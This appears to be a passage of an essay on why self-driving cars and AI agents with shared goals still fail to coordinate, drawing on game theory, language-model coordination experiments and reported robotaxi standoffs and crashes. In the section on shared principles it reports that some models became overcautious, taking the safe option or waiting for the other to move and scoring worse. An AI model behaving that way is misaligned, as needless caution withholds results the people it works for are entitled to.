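Law can make competing less attractive. In April 2026, the Swedish Transport Administration urged the European Union not to approve Tesla's supervised system unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits (Claims Journal, *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns*, 2026). The European version already has different speed controls from the American one (InsideEVs, *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*). In October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in school zones. The fleet concerned has about 1,000 vehicles, according to Lambert (2026), *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*.

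In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which a Waymo tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then suspended interstate driving nationwide and recalled its software. A human who drives badly risks their own licence, but when a company's cars all run similar software, a regulator may bar them all from a whole category of trips over a handful of incidents. This supports the first step of the argument, because a dangerous manoeuvre can cost a company far more than the damage to one car.

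Liability and insurance also discourage aggressive driving modes. Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny* quotes the insurance broker Gallagher on the mode's name: "This is the language of a nuclear verdict", meaning an exceptionally large jury award.

These pressures mainly help prevent danger and do much less to prevent delays. Lawfully squeezing into every gap or joining a crowded motorway may never lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Traffic rules can also conflict. In Ludwick's example, a delivery truck blocks a lane, and a driver must either cross a double yellow line or obstruct the traffic behind. Waymo now programs its cars to go round the truck.

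Repeated meetings can help with delays. Suppose the two cars in the route example take turns on the motorway, and if either breaks the pattern, both use the motorway from then on. A car due to take the coast road would get 3 instead of 2 today by cheating, but 3 instead of 6 on the next trip. Taking turns is worth continuing if, after each trip, the chance of another trip together is at least one in three.

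Two individual taxis in a large city may rarely meet again, but cars from two large fleets meet constantly. Their companies could therefore sustain such an arrangement if each could tell when the other's cars broke it. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car once and can't be identified afterward has no such reason to hold back.

Road pricing deals with congestion more directly. In the version with thousands of cars, a toll of 2 on the motorway would send one car in five to the coast road, which is the best split.

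| After a motorway toll of 4 | Car B takes the motorway | Car B takes the coast road |
|---|---|---|
| Car A takes the motorway | A gets −1, B gets −1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |
| Car A takes the coast road | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

The toll makes the cars' payoffs equal in every cell, so by Lewis's definition this is a game of pure coordination. The two self-interested cars now have identical goals, which the threat of a crash on the narrow street never gives them. They still need a way to decide which of them takes the motorway.

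## Why agents with the same goal still fail to coordinate

On the narrow street, cars with identical goals got stuck because nothing distinguished one from another. Agents that share exactly the same goal can fail to coordinate for other reasons, even when they can be distinguished. These reasons are relevant to the fourth step of the argument, that such failures should shrink as agents become more capable.

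### Incompatible conventions

Suppose two cars approach each other on an unmarked road, and each can keep to its left or its right. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash otherwise. Both cars get the same payoff in every outcome, and neither convention is better than the other. A car that learned to drive where everyone keeps left may therefore drive perfectly there but crash into oncoming cars where everyone keeps right.

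Hammond and colleagues contrast common-interest games with two-player games of pure conflict. In a game of pure conflict, an agent that plays its part of an equilibrium is guaranteed at least a certain payoff whatever its opponent does, so a developer can perfect the agent without knowing who the opponent will be. A self-driving car that keeps left has no such guarantee, because the outcome depends on whether the other cars also keep left.

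Agents often learn by practising with copies of themselves, a method called self-play, and they can pick up conventions that no other agent shares. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on four agents that start in the middle of a small grid and must each reach a different one of four destinations. The agents can share out the destinations in 24 equally good ways. If each agent picked a destination at random, they would cover all four only about 9 per cent of the time.

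Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with their own copies and 77 with agents from other runs of the same training program. Kang and colleagues trained agents alongside partners that lost points for entering randomly chosen positions, which forced the partners to find different ways of doing the task. Agents trained this way scored 982 with their own copies and 957 with separately trained ones.

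### A safe choice that displaces the best one

Two cars need to cross a river. A ferry would save each car 10 minutes compared with the road, but it sails only when two cars are on board. A car that waits alone eventually drives round instead and loses 20 minutes.

| | Car B takes the ferry | Car B takes the road |
|---|---|---|
| Car A takes the ferry | Both save 10 | A loses 20, B loses 0 |
| Car A takes the road | A loses 0, B loses 20 | Both lose 0 |

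This is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both cars do best by sharing the ferry, and neither would gain by switching to the road alone. But a car should choose the ferry only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to choose it too. If A assigns equal odds to B's two options, A should take the road. Game theorists therefore call the road the risk-dominant choice. In models where large populations adjust by trial and error and occasionally make mistakes, most agents tend to settle on the risk-dominant choice in the long run, even if everyone would be better off with the other.

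The cars in the ferry game don't have quite identical goals, because a car left waiting loses 20 minutes and the other loses nothing. If each car counted both cars' total time instead, the ferry would be worth trying whenever the other car was more than one-third likely to come, because a car that stayed away would count the 20 minutes its partner could lose. More generally, when two agents with identical goals have two choices each, and both kinds of mismatch are equally bad, the best outcome is always the risk-dominant one. Against a partner who is equally likely to do either, both choices carry the same risk of a mismatch, so the choice that can lead to the better match has the higher expected payoff.

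That protection weakens with more cars. Suppose the ferry sails only when *n* cars are on board, and each car still aims for the best total. Taking the ferry is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others come exceeds 2/(3*n*). With four cars, each of the others must be about 55 per cent likely to come, and with ten cars, about 74 per cent. Ten cars with the same goal may therefore all reasonably take the road.

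### What one car knows and the other does not

On the sloping version of the narrow street, the rule is that the car going downhill waits. Suppose car A is going uphill and its passenger wants to get out halfway, which will block the street for a minute. If A goes first, car B waits 65 seconds. It would be much better for B to go first, which would delay A by only 5 seconds. But if A holds back, B also waits, because it is following the rule and has no information about the passenger's stop. The standoff delays the cars by 60 seconds in total, even though they agree about which outcome is best.

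Two cars can both know a rule and still fail to coordinate because one can't be sure enough that the other knows it. Suppose the town reverses the priority rule so that B now goes first, and 99 per cent of cars have received the update, including A and B. A car on this street should go only if it is at least 99.997 per cent sure that the other will wait, but B can be only 99 per cent sure that A has the update. B therefore waits, and A also waits because it knows that B has priority.

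The cars lack common knowledge of the new rule. For a fact to be common knowledge, everyone must know it, everyone must know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. On the street, one message from A promising to wait would be enough, because A risks nothing worse than a standoff by waiting. With the ferry, both cars take a risk, so A wants to know that B has received its message, and B wants to know that A has received the reply. No number of further replies makes both completely certain, but a reliable radio can bring them close enough for most purposes.

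### Whose action caused the result

Agents that learn from experience also face the problem of credit assignment, which Hammond and colleagues describe as uncertainty about which agent's actions led to a good or bad outcome.

Suppose that on the narrow street A usually goes and B usually waits, and together they lose five seconds. One day both cars happen to try the opposite, and they again lose five seconds. A learns that waiting is as good as going, but this was true only because B went at the same time. The next time A waits, B waits too, as usual, and the cars lose a minute.

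In a large team, random variation in the shared result can also hide the effect of one agent's choice. Suppose 100 cars all learn from their total delay, and each car's delay varies randomly and independently by about 30 seconds from trip to trip. The total varies by about 300 seconds. If one car finds a way to save five seconds, it needs about 3,600 trips before the random error in the average total delay shrinks to the size of the saving. A car that learned from its own delay would need only about 36, but it would be pursuing its own goal instead of the team's. Engineers may therefore have to choose between fast learning and identical goals.

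Some training methods try to avoid that choice by splitting the team's result into a part for each agent. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) explains that these methods usually rely on a central system with access to every agent's information during training, and often struggle when the set of agents later changes. One company could train its fleet this way, but rival companies would have to pool their data first.

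### An early test with driving rules

Hammond and colleagues tested incompatible conventions in a simple driving experiment. They further trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, each on one country's rules for emergency vehicles. One learned the American rule of moving right, and the other learned the Indian rule of moving left. In each simulation, an ambulance approached the cars from behind on a two-lane road. A third model described the scene in words, and the two specialised models each chose an action, such as changing lanes or keeping the same speed.

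Their choices blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the extra training blocked it in only 2 of 40.

The experiment shows how two agents can fail together after each has learned a sensible rule, but it is weak evidence about how often real cars would fail. The researchers themselves put the opposite rules into the models, whereas a real car would know which country it was in. They also note that the experiment leaves out complex sensors and continuous steering. They compared the mixed pair with untrained models, not with two models that had learned the same country's rules, so the extra training itself may have caused some of the failures.

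### Other-play and Hanabi

Zero-shot coordination is coordination between independently built agents that have never interacted. Their developers may agree beforehand on a general method for training the agents, but not on a strategy for the particular game.

Other-play, a method from 2020, trains agents not to rely on arbitrary distinctions, since a stranger could draw them differently. Suppose two agents are rewarded only if they pull the same one of ten levers, where nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but two agents trained separately this way would match only one time in nine. With other-play, both choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that differs from all the others. The developers have to work out beforehand which distinctions are arbitrary, which is difficult in a complicated game.

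The usual test has been Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. The team can score up to 25. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early specialised programs scored about 24 with copies of themselves but far less with unfamiliar partners.

Later training methods solved this problem for partners trained the same way. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which a program scored 24.5 with its own copies and 24.4 with separately trained versions, but 11.6 with programs trained on records of human games. Agents trained by one method can thus learn a shared way of playing that works badly with other partners.

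### Cat and Dog

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies whether language models can coordinate with strangers in games simple enough to show why they fail. In one game, Cat and Dog, the players Alice and Bob share every payoff. Alice sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely, and Bob is behind a wall. Alice can end the game, give up some of the payoff to remove the wall, or signal to Bob by turning on a lamp on his side or leaving it off. Bob then names the animal or declines to guess.

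| Alice | Bob | Shared payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | Has no turn | 1 |
| Removes the wall for 5 | Sees the animal and names it | 5 |
| Uses the lamp | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Uses the lamp | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Uses the lamp | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

If Alice and Bob both know that a lit lamp means "cat", they get 10 every time. But it could equally well mean "dog". If Bob doesn't know which code Alice is using, he gets 0 on average by guessing, so he should decline and take 0.5. Using the lamp is better than removing the wall only if Alice is more than 75 per cent sure that Bob will read it her way. If they are strangers, she should remove the wall and take the safe 5, even though both would prefer 10.

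Many models used the lamp anyway. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer one code, but decided that turning the lamp on should mean the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 took the lit lamp as a warning and guessed "dog". In its reasoning, it called this "the natural convention" and never considered declining to guess.

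Gemini 3 Pro used its code consistently, so it did well with copies of itself. A developer who tested it only that way would have missed the problem. Some other models had no usable code. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the lamp on for either animal, so Bob learned nothing from it.

The models also could not reliably take advantage of meeting a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time when it had no information about its partner, but only about 5 per cent of the time when its instructions identified Bob as an identical copy. In the other cases with a copy, it turned the lamp on whichever animal it saw.

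The models' choices also changed when the researchers renamed the signals "red" and "blue" or translated the game into German, although the payoffs stayed the same. Models that wrote programs for the game often matched signals to animals in alphabetical order. That rule can produce different codes in different languages, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

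### Nine tasks and a set of shared principles

Cat and Dog is one of nine tasks in the study. Hayler and colleagues ran the models either as text agents, which choose each move during the game, or as code agents, which write a complete program for both players beforehand. Because of the cost, they used only code agents when pairing different models on all nine tasks. The models were Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

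The table gives the average scores, which can be compared only within a row. The scores in the last column are from models that had all received the same short set of written principles.

| Task | Both players from one program | Players from different models | Different models, with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.8 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| A similar signalling game over ten rounds | 96 | 25 | 36 |
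| The same, with scrambled signals | 73 | 51 | 44 |
| Tiny Hanabi: signal a card, one best code | 9.5 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Tiny Hanabi with two equally good codes | 9.9 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Brittle bridge: cross without staying on it together | −185 | −147 | −93 |
| Narrow tunnel: swap places | −11 | −22 | −16 |
| Matrix game: pick a row and a column that pay | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Permuted levers: find the same lever over ten rounds | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

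The narrow tunnel game is the most similar to the case of the two taxis. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five spaces and must swap places, but the middle space can hold only one agent at a time. On each turn, both agents choose at the same time whether to move or stay. If both try to enter the middle space, neither moves. The pair loses one point every turn.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that completed the tunnel task at a cost of 5 when one program controlled both agents. When each agent ran a program that Claude had written on a separate occasion, two of the three pairs failed. The average cost of 68 is consistent with one pair finishing at a cost of 5 and the other two still being stuck after 100 turns. Gemini 3 Pro's programs always had a cost of 5 with one another, but averaged 17 with other models' programs. Text agents did better on this task. GPT-5.2 failed in only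 2 per cent of its games with a copy of itself, and Grok 4.1 Fast never failed, although both had high failure rates in all of the other eight tasks except the levers.

The written principles told the models to avoid any code that they could swap for an equally good one, and any assignment of roles that they could reverse. Hayler and colleagues assume that rival developers could agree on such a text because it doesn't mention any particular game. The principles worked completely for text agents in Cat and Dog. When the researchers later paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination, the principles led every pair to the safe 5 in all five of its games. Worked examples of good coordination in other games did not have this effect.

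The benefits elsewhere were smaller. Each code agent contributed only six programs per task, so many of the differences in the last two columns of the table could be due to chance, including the improvement in the tunnel. The principles also made some agents too cautious. In the ten-round signalling game, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged 96 points by working out a signalling code as they played. With the principles, they took the safe option every time and scored 50.

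Caution is a particular problem when the safe option is to wait. On the brittle bridge, copies of Grok failed in 14 per cent of games without the principles and 30 per cent with them, because each waited for the other to step on first. Cars on the narrow street could get stuck in the same way. The rule "the uphill car goes first" assigns roles that could be reversed, and a car that refused to rely on it for that reason would stand still.

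### Whether more capable agents coordinate better

Hammond and colleagues expect more capable agents to miscoordinate less, and some evidence from Hanabi fits this. Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models from 2025 or earlier and found that stronger models also did better with partners other than themselves. The best averaged about 15 points out of 25, while experienced human players usually score 18 to 23.

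The results from Cat and Dog are much less orderly. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the right strategy for strangers, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, roughly 70 times the size of Qwen3-14B, did not. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 to 0.9 when its reasoning effort was raised from low to high. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made small models more likely to assume a shared code that didn't exist.

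Newer and larger models did benefit from more reasoning, but some benefited much more than others. The table shows how often each one removed the wall when playing Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than GPT-5.2, but it removed the wall much less often. Among Google's models, the newer one removed it more often. Gemini 3 Pro had relied on its private code, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, without any principles to guide it, scored exactly 5 as Alice in all 20 of its games, which is possible only by removing the wall.

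The study has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, but Chirra and colleagues tested both in a follow-up dated 30 November 2026. They gave each model two hours to write a program for a cooperative game, try it out and improve it. They told each model that its program should do well with partners produced by other models or other runs, but the model could test the program only against itself.

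One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two players prepare and deliver meals. The scores below come from a kitchen where the players have to establish a convention during the game.

| Agent | With its own partner | With an independently made partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 145 | −81 |
| Trained by other-play | 121 | −3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 127 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 180 | 155 |
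| Claude Opus 5 | 172 | 168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 |

The strongest models did almost as well with a stranger as with a familiar partner. The improvement wasn't entirely consistent, and in a second kitchen of this kind Claude Opus 5's score fell from 209 to 120. But programs written by different models also worked well together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 did best. In Yokai, a card memory game, both models scored higher with independently made partners than human pairs had in a small earlier test.

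Familiarity with the games probably doesn't fully explain how well the programs coordinated. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens, and the programs also coordinated well in two kitchens the researchers had just designed. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that training on similar text may still have given the models shared ideas about what is sensible, though people rely on a shared background too.

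These results support the fourth step much better than Cat and Dog does, but the two studies differ in more than the capability of their models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 took part in both. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always gambled on a private code in Cat and Dog but coordinated well with strangers in Overcooked. In Overcooked it could revise its program many times, and the program could watch its partner and adjust, whereas Cat and Dog allows only one signal and one guess. Nobody has published results for the two newest models on Cat and Dog or the narrow tunnel, so it is unclear whether they would handle a single, silent encounter any better.

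More capable models were better at whichever task they were set, but they did not automatically lose their private habits. When Chirra and colleagues changed the instructions to ask only for the highest score with the program's own partner, the more capable models scored higher, but the gap between their results with that partner and with strangers grew.

The choice of test partner therefore matters for taxi companies. A company that develops its cars mainly against copies of themselves is in effect optimizing them to coordinate with each other. Better software could then make its cars drive more smoothly together while making them harder for a rival's cars to deal with.

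## The record of self-driving cars meeting one another

If a company tests its cars mainly against copies of themselves, two Waymos should get past each other more easily than a Waymo and a Tesla. The cars of one robotaxi company serve the same principal and run much the same software, so they are the closest thing on public roads to agents with identical goals. Most of the evidence about such meetings comes from videos by passers-by and passengers, news stories about those videos, and the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

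### Meetings within one fleet

In late July 2024, Waymo's cars began honking at one another in a San Francisco lot where they waited between rides. A neighbour told the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) that he had expected them to be less trouble than the baseball crowds who used to park there, but they woke him at night. The company blamed a new feature that made a car honk when another vehicle reversed too close to it, according to a statement quoted in *Waymo driverless cars have gotten inexplicably chatty*. The feature had worked well in the city, but Waymo had not foreseen how often it would go off in its own lots. Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024) reported a promised fix in mid-August, but NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* found that the honking continued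 after at least two software updates.

The cars all had an interest in avoiding a bump, and honking helped them do so. The feature was presumably meant for human drivers, who stop when they hear a horn. It became a nuisance only when many cars that had it parked side by side.

A year later, on 30 July 2025, two Waymos collided in a car park at Phoenix airport while both were driving themselves. According to the account Waymo filed, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the cars had been parked next to each other. The first reversed out and stopped, ready to drive forward and to the left. While it was stopped, the car from the space on its left began to reverse out. The first car then moved off at 5 miles per hour, and its front left corner hit the other's right side. Nobody was hurt, but both cars were towed away. Teslarati described a video of the two cars still touching,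 and LatestLY reported Waymo's confirmation that neither had passengers.

Neither car had anyone on board to hurry for, and one company bore the cost of the damage to both, so a shared principal was not enough to prevent this collision. It is unclear from the crash report whether each car misjudged what the other would do or one failed to detect the other. A detection failure would be weak evidence about coordination, because the car might also have hit a human driver backing out of the same space.

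An earlier crash report also involved two Waymos, but one was parked in a valid space, according to the release notes for Waymo's safety data (Waymo, 2025). A parked car has no driving decisions to make, so that collision was not a failure of coordination either.

Waymos have also blocked one another without any serious impact. An Associated Press photograph in Newser shows two of them face to face in a San Francisco street in February 2023, shortly before they drove past each other. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a November 2024 video of a harder case. Two Waymos were stuck behind an Amazon van. A third had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the opposite direction, and a fourth was stuck behind the third. The published description doesn't say how the standoff ended.

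The clearest standoff within one fleet happened in early December 2025 on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco's North Beach. According to InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!*, two Waymos had touched, a third stopped facing the other way, and then none of them moved. Hoodline's *Robotaxi Showdown Traps Drivers on Quiet San Francisco Block* (2025) reports that the three cars boxed in residents and held up the drivers behind them. Carscoops adds that the street was a dead end and that a Waymo employee eventually came and cleared it.

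An expert quoted by California Insider said that each car acts independently to stay safe, which can cause confusion at close quarters. Cars with a common owner have the same goal but not necessarily a joint plan. Such standoffs may be fairly routine out of public view. In *Waymo crashes into a Waymo in a Phoenix parking lot*, Juurikas (2025) mentions, without giving figures, seeing them in the company's depots and sometimes on streets, and says they usually leave the cars stranded until a remote operator takes over.

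Other stoppages involving several Waymos look similar but have different causes. In April 2024, six of them blocked a San Francisco freeway ramp among traffic cones, and human drivers got out and moved the cones to get past. In November 2026, twenty-three Waymos queued behind a van on Brannan Street. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) attributes that queue to a double solid line that kept them from overtaking. In a video posted in May 2026, two Waymos stayed at a traffic light for 50 minutes. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* calls this a "standoff", but nothing suggests that the cars were waiting for each other.

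### Meetings between fleets

The first widely reported encounter between rival companies' self-driving cars took place in California in June 2015. Reuters, citing a Delphi employee who had been in the car, reported that a Google car had cut off a car from the parts maker Delphi and forced it to abandon a lane change. *Google’s self-driving Lexus cuts off self-driving Audi* (Snyder, 2015) repeated the story and added Delphi's denial. A spokesperson called it an ordinary interaction that an expert had described during a demonstration drive, "not a 'near miss'", and accused Reuters of misrepresenting the facts. Even in Reuters's account, one car gave way and the other went first, one of the two good outcomes on the narrow street.

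On 27 December 2024, a Waymo turning right in Los Angeles collided with a Serve Robotics delivery robot that was crossing the street and trying to mount the pavement. According to Landes, in *Waymo Robotaxi Collides with Delivery Robot in Los Angeles Intersection*, the Waymo braked hard but still hit the robot at 4 miles per hour. Neither was damaged, and both soon carried on.

The Waymo's software had classified the robot as an "inanimate object", so it didn't treat the robot as an agent with its own plans and couldn't coordinate with it. A human was also supervising the robot remotely, which means the encounter wasn't purely between two automated systems.

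Most of the later cases come from Austin. In the five-minute standoff of July 2025, the Tesla gave way to the Waymo. Thompson notes that many viewers suspected a remote operator had ended it, but that was a guess. If they were right, the two driving systems did not resolve the standoff themselves.

In February 2026, a driverless Tesla swerved to avoid hitting an oncoming Waymo that had turned onto the road and appeared to cross the yellow lines. Shaikh (2026), in *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo*, relies on a video from a social media influencer, who credited the Tesla with detecting the problem early. Waymo did not immediately comment.

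As of October 2026, Austin was the only city where Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox all ran robotaxis, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026). That month, a Waymo and a Zoox met head-on in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, and a Tesla Cybercab got caught in the jam. The person who filmed it said the Waymo kept edging forward. The Cybercab reversed to make room and came forward again several times, but this didn't break the deadlock. Neither the 凤凰网 article nor Herger's *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026) reports how it ended.

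On the narrow street, both cars get through when one presses forward and the other backs off. That failed here even though the Cybercab seems to have been willing to yield. With three vehicles, backing off helps only if it opens a usable gap and the right car takes it. The Waymo's persistence might reflect the company's push for more assertive driving, but no one can tell from a video whether a car is competing for the gap or misreading the other cars. Herger's simpler explanation is that developers trained these cars to cope with erratic human drivers, and other robotaxis are erratic in a different way.

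In early November 2026, a Cybercab was caught between two Waymos in another Austin standoff. Its passenger, Chase Dowling, said that one Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab just as the second came up behind. Alvarez (2026) includes Dowling's photographs in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* but doesn't report how the cars got free. The standoff began with one car's driving error, so only getting the three cars out again was a coordination problem.

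### A search for deadlocks in simulation

Researchers can also provoke standoffs deliberately. In *STCLocker*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a program that searches for traffic situations in which automated cars get stuck. They define a deadlock as a closed loop of cars, each waiting for the next. The loop might contain three cars, or only two, as when one wants to go straight across a junction, the other wants to turn left, and each stops to let the other go first.

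The program puts up to about six cars, all running the same driving software, into a simulated crossroads, T-junction, roundabout or motorway merge. When a car has stood still for five seconds, the program uses its earlier motion to predict where it was heading. If that path conflicts with another car's predicted path, the program records the stopped car as waiting for the other one. It counts a closed circle of such waits as a deadlock.

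If a simulation ends without one, the program scores how close the cars came to one, based on how often their paths crossed, how close together in time they reached a crossing point, and how slowly they were moving there. The program then shifts the cars' starting times so that they arrive together, or gives some of them new routes with more crossings, and builds on the versions that score better.

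Cheng and colleagues tested two research systems in CARLA, a driving simulator. Roach is a neural network that learned by trial and error. OpenCDA consists of separate modules written by engineers, and its cars can exchange information. For comparison, the researchers generated situations at random and used DoppelTest, an existing tool for finding safety problems among several automated cars. Each run lasted two hours. The table gives totals for the four road layouts, averaged over five runs, with the number of deadlocks that people confirmed by watching the recordings.

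| Search method | Roach, flagged | Roach, confirmed | OpenCDA, flagged | OpenCDA, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random situations | 7.6 | 5.4 | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 | 122.8 | 48.2 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that Roach's cars cooperate better than OpenCDA's, based on STCLocker flagging about half as many deadlocks for Roach. But most of that gap is false alarms, since the number of flagged deadlocks that were confirmed hardly differs between the two. The random situations support the conclusion better, because OpenCDA's cars got stuck in them four times as often as Roach's.

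The random situations also give a rough idea of how often cars get stuck in the simulator. Each simulation took about 57 seconds, so two hours on each of four layouts allowed about 500 simulations. By that estimate, Roach's cars got stuck in about 1 per cent of them and OpenCDA's in about 4 per cent. These rates do not apply to real traffic, because each simulation sends several automated cars through the same small area.

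In each test, all the cars ran the same software, as in a single company's fleet. OpenCDA's cars failed even though they exchanged information. In one motorway merge, a car slowed down to join a line led by a second car, while the second slowed down to keep clear of the first, until both were stuck. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenCDA's fixed rules for cooperating are too sensitive to the order in which the cars make decisions.

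The simulated cars also had perfect information about where everything was, so sensor error can't explain the deadlocks. Sensor noise in real cars could make the problem worse, or reduce it by breaking ties. The study did not test commercial robotaxi software or cars running different systems.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. These reports should include collisions between two automated vehicles, but those are hard to pick out. For example, the form for the Phoenix crash lists the other vehicle as an "SUV", and only the written narrative shows that it was another Waymo driving itself.

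In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read such narratives one by one for crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had often filed several reports on the same crash, so the researchers reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these, including 88 that happened off public roads, so they would have left out a car park collision like the one in Phoenix. They coded features such as the type of crash and whether the automated vehicle was the main contributor, but not whether the other vehicle was also automated. They consider reading narratives unsustainable as the fleets grow.

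The reporting rules also changed in June 2025. Companies previously had to report any contact that caused any damage. Waymo explains that a crash without injuries now generally counts only if it causes more than $1,000 of damage, if no other vehicle is involved, or if the company's vehicle hit the other one. Counts of minor collisions from before and after the change are therefore not comparable.

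Turning a count into a rate also requires knowing how far the cars drive. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that releases driverless mileage voluntarily.

The relevant measure here is how often automated cars meet, and mileage would still be a poor substitute for it. Suppose two rival fleets of 250 cars each are spread evenly over the same streets. There are 62,500 possible pairs with one car from each fleet. If both fleets double, there are 250,000, so rivals meet about four times as often while total mileage only doubles. Standoffs could therefore multiply in a city like Austin even if the cars handled each meeting slightly better.

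Crash data don't include standoffs between self-driving cars, because no collision occurs. The public learns of a standoff only if somebody films it and the video spreads. The robotaxi companies presumably know how often their staff have to free a car that is stuck facing another automated car, and that figure would be far more informative than any collection of videos.

### Standoffs, crashes and a shared principal

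In five of these cases, automated cars blocked one another: around the van in 2024, in North Beach, and three times in Austin. In three cases, two vehicles collided while neither was parked: in Phoenix, Los Angeles, and North Beach. The North Beach case counts as both a collision and a standoff. Eight entries are too few to estimate a ratio of standoffs to collisions. But companies must report most collisions and need not report any standoffs, so the missing cases are probably mostly standoffs. Standoffs therefore likely outnumber crashes, as one would expect if cars wait because a crash would be so harmful. The two collisions with a known speed were very slow, and reportedly none of the three injured anyone.

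Waymos have collided with each other and blocked each other even though they belong to one company, so sharing a principal doesn't prevent either kind of failure. These cases are the best real-world support for the idea that self-driving cars can fail through miscoordination alone. When two Waymos carry passengers, the passengers' interests may still conflict over who should wait, but that can't explain the collision of two empty Waymos in Phoenix.

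It is much harder to tell whether a shared principal makes failures less frequent. Three of the five standoffs involved rival companies, though a Waymo in San Francisco probably meets other Waymos far more often than Waymos and Teslas meet in Austin. Rivals might get stuck more often per meeting, but it is equally possible that people are keener to film them. The person who posted the first Austin standoff called himself a "Tesla geek", and Juurikas complained that hardly any news outlets had covered the Phoenix crash and wondered how they would have treated one between two Teslas.

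A standoff does seem easier to clear when the cars share a principal. In North Beach, one Waymo employee had the authority to move all three cars. In the Austin standoff of November 2026, the Cybercab had one Waymo against its nose and another behind it, so Tesla could probably have done little to free it until Waymo moved one of its cars.

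## Conventions, traffic rules and communication between vehicles

If the robotaxis that got stuck in Austin could have exchanged messages, one might have asked another to back up. When cars share a goal, one can announce that it will wait, and the other can believe it and go, though communication alone may not always be enough.

### Why a car can believe "I will wait"

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and don't bind the sender. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can still be informative, because a misinformed listener's mistakes also hurt the speaker if the two parties' interests are close enough.

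Two tests apply to an announcement about what the speaker will do. It is self-committing if carrying it out is the speaker's best choice once the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. On the narrow street, where a crash counts as a million seconds lost for each car, a standoff as 30 and giving way as 5, both possible announcements pass both tests.

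| Car A announces | If B believes it, should A do it? | Would A say it while planning the opposite? |
|---|---|---|
| "I will wait" | Yes: A loses 5 by waiting and 1,000,000 by going | No: both cars would go |
| "I will go" | Yes: A loses 0 by going and 30 by waiting | No: both cars would wait |

The table counts only A's own delay, so the cars' goals are not quite identical. Their announcements are still believable because neither car would gain by lying about its next move.

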